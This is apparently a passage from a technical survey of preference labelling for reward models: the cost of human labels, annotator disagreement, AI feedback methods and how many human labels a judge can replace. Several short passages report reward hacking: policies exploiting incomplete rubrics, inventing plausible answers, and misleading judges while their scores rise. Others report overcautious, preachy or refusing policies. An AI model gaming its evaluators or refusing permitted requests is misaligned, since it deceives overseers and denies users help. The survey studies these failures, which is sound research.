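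This saving means losing a readable explanation. Yuan and colleagues trained a separate model to turn the internal steps back into text, and it recovered many of the points in the original evaluations. But they tested it on steps derived from a teacher's written evaluation, and explaining those is easier than explaining a judgement LatentGRM reached by itself.

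## Why human preference labels are hard to scale

Skywork-Reward-V2 was trained on 26 million preference pairs, but people fully checked fewer than 500,000 of them. Paying ordinary annotators to compare all 26 million would cost less than one might expect. It would be harder to collect the labels quickly and to make them useful for training a reward model.

### Price and time

Liu and colleagues at Skywork estimate that each pair their trained annotators labelled cost $0.10 to $0.70 and took 10 seconds to 5 minutes. Other estimates are similar. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates $0.67 for comparing two summaries, over ten times its estimate for an AI label. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports 6.3 yuan (about $0.88) for a pair labelled by three people, and *Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites $0.50 to $1.00 for a single labelled example. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), people classified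 short TikTok comments for about 8 cents each. That is probably close to the minimum, since comparing two full responses takes longer.

Experts cost far more. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), so five minutes of a lawyer's time costs about $33.

| Annotators | Cost per comparison | Cost of 26 million |
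|---|---|---|
| Skywork's, lowest estimate | $0.10 | $2.6 million |
| Skywork's, highest estimate | $0.70 | $18.2 million |
| Three people per pair | $0.88 | $23 million |
| A lawyer for five minutes | $33 | $870 million |

Time is the tighter constraint. Skywork's team of fewer than 20 annotators labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week over roughly nine months. At that pace, labelling 26 million pairs would take 167 to 250 years. A workforce 100 times as large would still need about two years.

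A large AI company could afford the ordinary labels. *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) cites an estimate that Meta spent about $8 million on preference data for Llama 2, and spending on all kinds of human data has since grown greatly. Mercor, which recruits professionals to train and evaluate models, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, relays these figures from The Information and adds that about two thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* relays a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. Mercor's revenue and the Chinese labs' spending both cover much more than preference labels, but $18.2 million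 is only 3% of Mercor's half-year revenue.

Smaller teams have a harder time getting human data. According to the RLHF Book, a typical contract costs about $500,000, and much of the first batches is thrown out while the buyer and the vendor work out what they want. Vendors also have a limited supply of annotators and favour customers with big budgets. The contracts often forbid releasing the data, which helps explain why public datasets are small. Chatbot Arena Conversations has 33,000 human comparisons, and OASST1, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and rated, has 461,000 quality ratings.

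### Errors and real disagreements

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) measured how well annotators agree. Three to five people judged each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.489, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

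The team raised this to 0.878, mostly by discarding disagreement. They kept the three most similar judgements of each pair, then dropped the 10% of pairs where even these were more than two points apart. They also dropped the 22% whose average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs. The filtering removes careless labels, but it also removes pairs on which thoughtful people differ, so a reward model trained on the remaining pairs learns from few contested cases.

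Unreliable labels carry surprisingly little information. Suppose that either response is equally likely to be the better one and that an annotator picks the better one with probability p. The label then carries

$$I(p) = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \ \text{bits}.$$

A comparison that is right 75% of the time carries about 0.19 bits of information, and one that is right 90% carries about 0.53, nearly three times as much.

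If labelers' errors are independent, having five people label the same pair and taking the majority verdict raises accuracy from 75% to 90%. That verdict carries 0.52 bits, while one label on each of five different pairs would carry 0.94 bits in total. If a reward model can average out errors across similar pairs, the money is better spent on new pairs.

This calculation assumes that one response really is better. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, give three reasons why judgements vary: people apply subjective criteria, weight them differently, and miss differences between the responses. Only the third is clearly an error.

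When annotators disagree, the split in their labels can't be used to tell mistakes from differences of opinion, however many annotators there are. Asking everyone the same question twice could distinguish them, because most people who had made a mistake would change their answer, while those with a real preference would repeat it, but this would double the cost.

### Answers that annotators can't check

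Adding annotators can even make labels worse when a wrong answer is persuasive, because voting reinforces shared mistakes, as it does with reasoning judges. If each annotator has a 70% chance of choosing the wrong answer, a majority of five annotators will choose it 84% of the time. A policy trained on these labels learns to write persuasively whether or not its answers are right.

*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that chatbots trained on people's ratings became good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable to be really useful. Software was an exception, because a program can check whether code runs. The article is a journalist's account of an industry trend rather than an experiment, so it doesn't show how often annotators were fooled.

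*WorldPM* has more systematic evidence that some labels depend on appearance. Wang and colleagues adjusted their reward models' test results for differences in length, lists, headings and bold text. The adjustment substantially changed the results on votes from Chatbot Arena users and on GPT-4's labels, but barely changed them on HelpSteer2, where trained annotators followed guidelines. HelpSteer2 also had strict quality control, so the annotators' skill may not fully explain the difference. Preferring certain formatting is also a less serious problem than believing a false answer.

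Skilled annotators can help. *MM-RLHF* (2025), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, used more than 50 annotators and 8 research experts, and found that human experts compared responses much better than GPT-4o did. GPT-4o is now an old model, so this is weak evidence about current ones. *MM-RLHF* also acknowledges that the cost of human annotation makes its approach hard to scale.

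Expert labels cost even more when the answers are long. If a lawyer needs an hour to check each of two draft contracts, one comparison costs $800. A budget of $500,000 then buys 625 comparisons, while at $0.70 each it would buy about 714,000. The lawyer's judgment is worth the money only if an hour per draft is enough to find the mistakes.

### Labels that go out of date

A preference label compares two responses, usually from an earlier version of the policy. As training changes what the policy writes, the label becomes less relevant. For instance, Razin and colleagues found that their reward models ranked the policy's responses less accurately when trained on other models' responses.

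In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind compared several schedules for collecting labels, using a 9-billion-parameter policy. In the offline schedule, the starting policy generates all the responses that annotators compare. In the periodic schedule, the researchers train a new policy after every 25,600 choices and use it to generate the next batch of responses. In the online schedule, they update both the reward model and the policy after every 64 choices, so annotators always compare recent responses.

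The full online method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline training on 200,000. This gain comes only partly from using fresh responses. The method also selects informative comparisons and adds a small positive constant to every reinforcement signal, which keeps the policy from collapsing partway through training. The choices came from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with human annotators.

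Human annotators could probably keep up with this schedule. At 64 choices per update, 20,000 choices take about 313 updates. If 64 people worked at the same time and each took five minutes per choice, labeling would add about 26 hours to the training run. But the developer would have to keep all 64 people on call and repeat the labeling for each new model.

Teams without a labelling workforce look for substitutes. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) reports that a human-labelled dataset consisting entirely of the current model's responses is costly and difficult to maintain. Its team instead combined public datasets with their own and filtered the result by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model finds a text. This improved a 7-billion-parameter policy without new human labels.

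The RLHF Book points out that people's preferences also change, both during and after labelling. A label can therefore go out of date even if the policy still writes the same responses.

### Languages, subjects and people left out

*Multilingual Large Language Models* describes public preference datasets as scarce and multilingual ones as rarer still. Covering many kinds of user takes a lot of labels because the categories multiply. With 20 languages, 50 subjects and 10 groups of users, there are 10,000 combinations, and collecting 1,000 comparisons for each would take 10 million comparisons. For some combinations, such as Icelandic tax law, there may be very few people to ask.

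A reward model may not need labels for every subject, though. Wang and colleagues trained one model on votes from all of StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, and another only on votes from its mathematics forum. The two models scored 62.8 and 62.9 at predicting human votes in PPE, and the mathematics model did slightly better on RM-Bench. Apparently much of what makes an answer good carries over between subjects. These tests provide little evidence on whether preferences carry over between languages or cultures.

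Labels from paid annotators also may not reflect what ordinary users prefer. The RLHF Book lists this as an open question, along with whether annotators follow the instructions or their own values. Collecting more labels from the same workforce would not answer either question.

### Whether more labels help

Forum votes cost a developer almost nothing, so *WorldPM* could test what happens when human preference labels are plentiful. Its largest model kept improving on tests with clear answers, but predictions of subjective preferences soon stopped improving or got worse, whether those preferences came from Chatbot Arena users, HelpSteer2's trained annotators or GPT-4.

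Part of the reason more training data didn't help on subjective tests seems to be that those tests favour long answers, while the models came to rely less on length. Early in training, the models predicted forum users' preferences correctly about 82% of the time when users preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of the time when they preferred the shorter one. Further training mainly improved the second figure. But more data still didn't help on subjective tests after Wang and colleagues corrected for style, and they did not determine why.

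Forum votes can still reduce the number of labels that need to be purchased. The team trained 72-billion-parameter reward models on about 7,000 comparisons from HelpSteer2. Training the models on forum votes beforehand raised their accuracy on PPE's human votes from 64.8% to 66.7%, and on its programming questions from 70.5% to 78.8%. When the team instead used 800,000 comparisons from another collection, the gains were only 0.8 and 0.1 points.

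Returns to more labels may diminish even when everyone agrees on which response is better. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) treats training as a search for the best response. A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M responses. If the responses' qualities are unrelated, the labels provide no information about responses outside the dataset, so the most a policy can do is choose the best response in it. The best of a large sample improves very slowly as the sample grows. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 100 responses is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is 3.9 above.

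They prove that the gain in average quality over the starting policy, Δ, satisfies

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the maximum KL divergence allowed between the policy and the starting policy, and p is the share of all responses relevant to a given prompt. If K is much smaller than the logarithm, training can't make full use of the labels. If K is much larger, training risks overoptimization, because the labels don't support such a large change. A developer with few labels should therefore stop training sooner.

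This theory mostly leaves out how real reward models generalize from one response to others. The researchers tested its prediction by training scalar models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then using each model to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses. The gain in quality closely followed the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, even when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. Going from 300,000 to 26 million comparisons, 87 times as many, would raise that square root by only 16%, so the gain would grow little if the pattern continued.

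A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied both the labels and the final scores, so human labels might behave differently. All the responses came from one fixed policy. Asghari and colleagues expect a much steeper improvement when the labeled responses come from the policy as it changes, and project that a million choices with their method would match a billion offline ones. They had only 200,000 training prompts, so the projection is a long extrapolation.

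### Choosing which pairs to label

If most comparisons add little, a developer can try to pay only for the useful ones. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos propose Swiss InfoGain, which pairs responses whose comparison is hard to predict, much as a Swiss chess tournament pairs players with similar results. The method measures this difficulty as p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that the first response wins. An even match scores 0.25, while a match with 90–10 odds scores 0.09.

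In simulations with 100 items of fixed quality, Swiss InfoGain used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while a Bradley-Terry model fitted to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to outperform it. But 2,500 comparisons still means that each item is compared about 50 times. Preference datasets usually contain only a few responses to each of many prompts, so a tournament among the responses to one prompt would have far fewer pairs to choose from.

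A pair of responses that the reward model rates 50–50 can also be a poor choice to label. The label will be informative if the model predicts 50–50 because it has seen nothing similar, but random if people are evenly divided. Because p(1 − p) is the same in both cases, Asghari and colleagues give their reward model several output networks to estimate its own uncertainty, which more labels can reduce.

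Researchers disagree about which pairs are best to label. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) also favours near-ties. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) instead prioritize pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. They report results as good as or better than those from fixed datasets, with as little as a sixth of the annotations. Both could be right, because near-ties help a reward model learn fine distinctions, while clear cases have more reliable labels and give the policy a stronger contrast to learn from.

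*Random Is Hard to Beat* found no consistent benefit from selecting which response pairs to label. Its method chose the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest predicted difference. In online DPO with policies of up to 7 billion parameters, the method did no better than random pairs in win rate, and each round of labelling and training took about 20 times as long. The method did prevent some runs with a 2-billion-parameter model from losing general ability. Both the selected and the random pairs were fresh responses from the current policy, so fresh responses may account for more of the gain in Asghari and colleagues' experiment than selection does.

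The study tested only one selection method and used AI judges. The extra computing time matters less with human annotators, because saving even a few hours of a lawyer's work could pay for it.

### Asking for more than a choice

Annotators can also provide more information about each pair. In HelpSteer2-Preference, they recorded whether the preferred response was slightly better, better or much better. Multiplying each pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3, respectively, raised a 70-billion-parameter scalar model's RewardBench score from 91.5 to 92.7.

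The annotators also wrote their reasons, but training a model to imitate them didn't help. A model trained to write a justification before its verdict scored 88.1, while one trained only to name the better response scored 90.0. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* instead used the written critiques in HelpSteer3 to check a judge's reasoning. A correct verdict earns a reward of 1, plus a bonus if the judge's main points sufficiently match the human ones. For two judges with 7 and 8 billion parameters, this worked better than rewarding correct verdicts alone. Human critiques may therefore be more useful for checking a judge's reasoning than as text to imitate, although the two studies used different models and data.

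Written reasons also help separate errors from opinions. Another person can check whether a response gives the wrong date, but whether it is too formal may be a matter of taste. However, writing a critique takes longer than choosing between responses.

*Scaling Up AI Alignment* (Singh, 2026) suggests asking people to write rubrics, which are criteria for a good answer that AI judges can then apply. Unlike a label, a criterion still applies when the policy starts writing different responses. 凤凰网 reports that AI companies have already paid professionals billions of dollars to define good work in fields without objective tests. On one Mercor project, several hundred people wrote example requests, ideal answers and detailed lists of criteria, and each task took hours.

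### What more money would change

A large developer could mostly solve the problems of price, careless errors and outdated labels by spending more. It could also improve coverage wherever it can hire qualified people, but it can't quickly increase the number of specialists in a small language.

Spending more on labels won't resolve real differences of opinion, because someone still has to decide whether the policy should follow the majority, adapt to each user or do something else. It also won't produce a reliable label for an answer that no available expert can check. In other cases, extra labels still help, but less and less. A developer who already has hundreds of thousands of comparisons would therefore probably gain more from fresher responses or better-qualified annotators than from another million labels of the same kind.

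## The cases for and against replacing human labels

A developer who wants to rely less on annotators can have a language model label some or all of the preference pairs. People may still write the criteria that the model applies and test the finished policy, but the developer can also give either task to a model.

The risk depends on which of these jobs people keep. If a model labels every pair but people test the resulting policy, they may notice that the labels were bad. If the same model also tests the policy, it may overlook the faults that its labels caused.

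### How AI feedback works

Anthropic published the best-known early method in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022), which aimed to train a harmless assistant without any human labels about harm. The researchers started with a model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless, and gave it prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model recommended an app. The researchers then told it to criticize its answer according to a written principle and rewrite it, and the new answer advised against the hacking. They did this four times per prompt, choosing a principle at random each time, and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

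In the second stage, the fine-tuned model generated two responses to each of 182,831 prompts, and a feedback model chose between them using one of 16 principles. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The team combined these labels with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained a scalar reward model on the mixture, and continued with ordinary RLHF. People still supplied 43% of the comparisons, all of the principles and the final evaluation.

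The reward model learned from the feedback model's probabilities, which worked much better than plain A or B labels. When the feedback model reasoned first, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, and the policy learned to give more extreme responses. The team therefore limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60%, so that the reward model wouldn't learn a large gap between scores even when the feedback model was very confident.

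A language model can also judge responses directly during training, without a labelled dataset or a separately trained reward model. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee and colleagues at Google) calls this direct RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). The judge rates each response from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average rating weighted by the judge's probabilities, rescaled to between −1 and 1. If the judge gives 7 and 8 a probability of 50% each, the average is 7.5 and the reward is 0.44. A general-purpose judge also goes out of date less than a reward model trained on an earlier policy's responses, though a policy can still learn to produce responses that the judge overrates.

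The newest of the main forms is the rubric, a list of criteria written for a particular prompt. Lambert reprints one for a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition about ancient mysteries. Its ten criteria include hard rules, such as naming exactly five artifacts, and softer principles, such as avoiding irrelevant detail. A judge checks the response against each criterion, and the results determine the reward. In a template for science questions, a model reads a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria, weighted from 1 to 5 for good qualities and negatively for common mistakes. If three criteria are weighted 5, 3 and 1, and a response meets the first and third, a simple weighted score would be 6/9, or 0.67.

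Rubrics allow reinforcement learning on questions that have no single right answer, but a policy earns nothing for a quality the rubric leaves out. The curator's rubric requires information to be communicated accurately, but no criterion covers whether the artifacts exist. A policy could probably earn most of the points by inventing five plausible artifacts. In their survey of reward models for reasoning, Liu and colleagues report that policies exploit incomplete rubrics and judges' mistakes, so a higher rubric score doesn't always mean a better response.

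People can also contribute by providing preferences to train the model that writes the rubrics. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) tested this for long research reports. General, human-written rubrics predicted human preferences hardly better than chance. Models trained to write a separate rubric for each request, with human preferences as the main reward, reached about 65% accuracy.

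### The case for AI labels

AI labels are much cheaper than human ones. In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated that a GPT-4 label cost 6 cents, which covered judging the pair twice, once in each order, reading 830 tokens and writing 61 each time. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports spending about $4,000 on 100,000 GPT-4 judgements, or 4 cents each. In 2026, Lambert gave figures of under 1 cent for an AI label and from $1 to over $10 for a human one. Skywork-Reward-V2 used 26 million pairs. Labelling that many would cost $260,000 with AI labels at 1 cent each and $26 million with human labels at $1 each.

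A small judge costs even less. At *SeekJudge*'s prices for models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, labelling all 26 million pairs would cost about $2,400 if they were as short as those of Lee and colleagues. Lambert adds that human labour costs about the same from year to year, while models get cheaper and better at judging.

AI labels are also quick to replace when a developer wants to reward something different. Anthropic's earlier annotators had chosen the less harmful response, which was often evasive. By the time of *Constitutional AI*, the company wanted a model that explains its objections, but the old labels still favoured evasion. Changing them would have meant asking people to compare the responses again. The policy trained on AI labels became preachy with too much training, and told users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to questions about racism. The team rewrote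 some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

The same speed keeps labels up to date, because a judge can compare the current policy's responses at every training step. Doing this with annotators requires dozens of people on call. A judge can also apply the same instructions every time, without fatigue.

Bai and colleagues also value being able to read the criteria. Even if a developer publishes tens of thousands of labels, nobody can summarize what they teach, but a list of 16 principles is short enough for anyone to read and object to one. Bai and colleagues argue that developers always choose some principles, even if they keep them hidden. They chose their own in an ad hoc way and thought that a wider group of people should write future versions.

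Finally, they expect AI to surpass people at more and more tasks, so people will need its help to supervise it. For this to work, they say, the judge's abilities must keep pace with the policy's, and the judge must remain aligned with people's goals.

### The case for keeping people

For many requests, people's preferences determine what counts as a good answer. If an AI judge rates a story as moving but the readers it was written for find it dull, the rating is wrong. Liu, Shi and Sun therefore treat an AI label as a proxy for the label a person would give, and someone has to measure how well the two match.

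This argument is weaker for questions of fact. If a wrong answer persuades annotators but not a judge, the judge's label is better. Paid annotators are also only a proxy for the people who will use the model.

A second objection is that an AI judge's errors don't cancel out. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Suppose two answers are equally good but one is longer. If half the annotators pick the longer one 60% of the time and the other half pick the shorter one 60% of the time, the labels split evenly and the reward model learns to score the answers equally. If a single AI judge picks the longer one 60% of the time, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and more labels from the same judge would only make it estimate that gap more precisely. Training can then magnify the gap until the policy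 nearly always writes longer answers.

Human annotators share biases too, as Anthropic's evasive answers show, so AI judges differ from them in degree. A developer can also vary the principle given to the judge. Bai and colleagues found that drawing from 16 principles made their reward model noticeably more robust than using one principle for every label, though this helps only with errors that depend on the principle.

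Lee and colleagues warn that a policy may amplify the biases it picks up from AI labels. In areas such as medicine, law and employment, they think the gold standard should be human experts who assign preferences according to strict rules.

People may also lose track of what the policy is learning. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that AI supervision further automates decisions and may obscure them. A reader can learn from their principles what the feedback model was asked to do, but not how it applied a word like "ethical" in 182,831 cases. Annotators have to read the responses, so they may notice when a policy develops a strange habit. In the experiment that used gpt-oss-120b as the reference evaluator, a policy learned to mislead judges while its scores kept rising, and the researchers discovered this by reading its outputs. A developer can get some of this protection without human labels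 by having people read samples during training.

### How many human labels a judge can save

A developer who relies on a judge still needs some human labels to check it. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows how many human labels a judge can save when the goal is to measure how often a model's responses are good.

Relying on the judge alone can put models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets those 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets those 80 and 10 more. If the judge's answers are the answer key, A scores 95 and B scores 90, because a model loses a point whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. Dorner and colleagues used Llama-3-70B's answers, which were 79% accurate, as the key for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The ranking of the ten leading models changed drastically.

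The remedy is to estimate the judge's bias on a small sample and subtract it. Let s be 1 if people approve a response and 0 if they don't, and let s̃ be the judge's verdict. With N verdicts from the judge alone and n responses that both have judged, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(s_j - \tilde s_j\big).$$

If the judge approves 80% of 10,000 responses, that figure can be corrected using a sample of 500 that people also label. If the judge approves 80% of the sample and people approve 70%, subtracting the 10-point difference gives a corrected estimate of 70%. This estimate is right on average, but still uncertain because the correction comes from only 500 responses.

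Dorner and colleagues measure the benefit by a factor τ. If τ is 2, then 500 human labels combined with the judge give as precise an estimate as 1,000 human labels alone. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge and the best possible weighting,

$$\tau \le \frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

where ρ is the correlation between the human verdicts and the judge's. They prove that no other unbiased method using only these verdicts can beat this limit. They also prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model's responses are good. In that case τ is at most 2, so the judge saves at most half of the human labels.

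The limit holds even for accurate judges, because a good model makes few mistakes. Suppose 900 of a model's 1,000 responses are good, and the judge rejects 50 of these and approves 50 of the 100 bad ones. It agrees with people 90% of the time and happens to approve the right number of responses, 900, but the developer can't know that number is right without human labels. The judge has also made as many mistakes as the model it checks. ρ² is about 0.20 and τ about 1.25, so the judge saves only a fifth of the human labels.

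In tests on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chat responses, τ stayed below 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts raised τ somewhat, but it stayed below 2 when the judge was weaker than the model it was judging.

The theorem assumes that the developer picks responses for human labelling at random and has no other information about the judge's errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's rates of false approval and false rejection into the estimate. A developer with reliable limits on those rates from elsewhere would have extra information, so the theorem wouldn't apply.

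The more important assumption is that the judge is no more accurate than the model. If judging a task is easier than doing it, the judge may make fewer mistakes. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can raise τ to as much as 4. For evaluation, then, judges save the most labels on weaker models and on work that is easy to check, and the fewest on a new model that may be better than any available judge, which is where developers most need help. The same limit applies to crowdworkers who are less accurate than the model, if the standard is an expert's verdict.

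### From evaluation to training

The theorem is about estimating one model's average score, so it doesn't set a minimum number of human labels for training. Training with a biased judge can still improve a policy, and a policy sometimes improves faster with an inaccurate reward model than with an accurate one. But training also carries a risk that evaluation doesn't, because it pushes the policy toward responses that the judge overrates.

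Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same kind of correction to DPO. They explain that adding a few human labels to a large AI-labelled dataset doesn't generally remove the bias. Suppose people choose the shorter answer 60% of the time and the judge 30% of the time. Mixing 1,000 human labels with 99,000 AI labels gives 30.3%, hardly different from the judge alone. Their method has the judge label the human-labelled pairs as well, and uses the difference to correct the loss:

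$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{AI}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\big[\ell_i(\text{AI label}) - \ell_i(\text{human label})\big].$$

Here ℓ_i is the DPO loss on pair i. In the example, the judge is 30 points too low, and subtracting that error brings the estimate back to 60%.

The weight w_i is needed when the human-labelled responses came from a different model than the AI-labelled ones. If both responses in a human-labelled pair are twice as probable under the model that generated the AI-labelled responses as under the model that generated the pair, the pair counts four times as much. For long responses, the weights can become very large because small differences in probability multiply over every token. A few pairs could then dominate the correction, so it works best when the human-labelled and AI-labelled responses come from the same model.

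### What developers use

Developers have adopted AI feedback widely without giving up human data. According to Lambert, whose account covers models up to 2026, Anthropic still uses Constitutional AI, has updated its constitution, and has experimented with principles written by outside groups. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing how its models should behave, and trained reasoning models such as o1 to refer to its written safety policies. For several Nemotron models, NVIDIA has combined human preferences bought from Scale AI with feedback from language models.

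Public accounts are less informative about which kind of reward model developers use. Lambert says that a language model labeling pairs now usually explains its reasoning before choosing, so the labels come from a reasoning judge even if a scalar model later learns from them. Developers have released specialized judges such as Prometheus, but few documented training recipes use them, because the leading general models already judge well. The institute Ai2 and the company Hugging Face used DPO, which needs preference labels but no separate reward model, for the preference training of their open models Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3.

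Other developers have moved towards tasks that need no preference labels. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) describes automated pipelines that generate checkable tasks with reference solutions and reward signals. DeepSeek used standard training methods and attributes essentially all of the gains to better data and training environments.

The coding company Cursor uses a judge's written output directly to train its Composer 2.5 model. The judge looks for common bugs in the policy's attempts and inserts a hint where it finds one. The policy then learns to write, without the hint, what it would have written with it. This preserves some of the explanation that GRPO would discard by reducing the judgement to a number.

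Lambert advises newcomers to try AI feedback first and expects larger operations to add human data later. He reports that many companies regard their human data as a major technical advantage, although academic researchers often get strong results with AI labels alone. Human data may give companies finer control over how their products behave, which could explain why they value it, but he knows of no study that has tested this.

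## What happens when AI labels replace human ones

*RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a 2023 Google paper, tested whether AI labels can replace human ones. The researchers took existing human comparisons of Reddit post summaries, helpful chatbot replies and harmless chatbot replies. They had PaLM 2 L, the largest of the three language models they tried as labellers, judge the same pairs. They trained one scalar reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then trained a small PaLM 2 policy against each. People compared the policies' outputs, and the table shows how often they preferred the first policy in each row.

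| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful replies |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels against the starting policy | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels against the starting policy | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 52% |

On these two tasks, the differences between AI and human labels are not statistically significant. For harmlessness, raters judged each reply by itself. They found 64% of the starting policy's replies harmless, 76% after training on human labels and 88% after training on AI labels. The lead of AI labels over human labels is significant, but raters didn't score these replies for helpfulness, so a policy that refused more often could also have done well.

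Both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the starting policy, and the extra length accounted for more than half of each one's lead over it. When Lee and colleagues estimated the results for summaries of equal length, the policy trained on AI labels beat the starting policy 59% of the time, and the policy trained on human labels beat it 61%.

The tie doesn't show that the AI labels were as good as the human ones. PaLM 2 L matched the human label on 78% of summary pairs, even though the team tested only pairs where the annotators were confident. On helpful replies it matched at most 69%. The reward models trained on AI labels were also worse at predicting people's choices, by 5.1 points on summaries and 8.2 on helpful replies.

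Mediocre labels may be good enough for summarization, though one test suggests that better labels still help. The smallest PaLM 2 model agreed with people only 62.7% of the time, and on 56% of pairs it chose the same position after the two responses were swapped. A policy trained on its labels still beat the starting policy 68% of the time. At equal length the figure was 59%, the same as with the large labeller. In the other test, a better prompt raised the large labeller's agreement with people from 76.1% to 78.0%, and people preferred the resulting policy to the one from the weaker prompt 59% of the time.

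People also influenced the AI labels. For each task, the team chose the prompt whose labels best matched a sample of 3,000 to 4,000 human labels.

Liu, Shi and Sun still cite this experiment in 2026 as evidence that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue. Policies now write longer and more technical responses, which are harder to judge, but AI judges have also improved a lot. A repeat of the experiment could therefore favour either human or AI labels.

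### How Skywork combined people and AI judges

In a 2025 experiment, Liu and colleagues at Skywork found a large gap between labels from AI judges alone and labels that people had helped to produce. They measured the accuracy of reward models rather than the quality of policies. They started with 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, whose existing labels varied widely in quality, and tried to identify which labels to trust.

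The first stage runs for eight rounds. Language models describe each pair, noting the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice is, and what a good response needs. They also write a guideline for judging that pair. People then verify a small set. They must use a search engine to check facts and have a language model run any code, but they make the final decision themselves.

The team trains a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and tests it on the human-verified ones. For every verified pair it gets wrong, a search retrieves eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. When the reward model is right but unsure, the search retrieves fewer:

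$$k = \lceil 8\,(1-p) \rceil,$$

where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. At 60% the search retrieves four pairs, and at 95% only one. New labels therefore go mostly to the kinds of pair on which the reward model is weak.

Several language models label the retrieved pairs. Each model receives up to eight similar pairs that people have verified, and labels the new pair several times. The team takes a majority vote within each model and then combines the results across models. This stage produced about a million pairs.

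The second stage covers the rest of the pool without human labelling. It uses the best reward model from the first stage and a "gold" reward model trained only on human-verified pairs. Where the best model disagrees with an existing label, the language models judge the pair, again using verified examples. A pair is kept if its label agrees with the gold model and with either the best model or the language models. About 26 million pairs remained.

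People did a tiny part of the labelling. The paper reports fewer than 500,000 fully verified pairs, but nine months at the annotators' reported pace would produce only about 80,000 to 120,000, which is less than half a percent of the final dataset.

People judged a sample of the results to check the second stage. They agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept and with 92% of its reversals. If the first figure holds for the whole dataset, people would dispute about 3.6 million of the 26 million labels. When two older Skywork reward models were used as filters, people agreed with only 57% and 61% of their reversals.

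### What the people added

Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the initial dataset did not produce a better reward model. In a test of the first round, filtering new pairs with AI judges alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering them with people raised it by 2.3. Showing the AI judges similar human-verified examples added another 0.9 points.

A separate test varied the help that annotators received. The starting reward model scored 71.0.

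| Who labelled the new pairs | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw only the conversation and responses | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| People who also saw the AI-written descriptions and guidelines | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| People who also had search and AI tools | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Each group of labels covered a different set of pairs, and the choice of pairs alone could account for differences of up to 0.6 points. The gain from unaided people could therefore be due to chance, and it is barely larger than the 0.1-point gain from AI judges alone. The best "human" labels came from people using search engines and language models.

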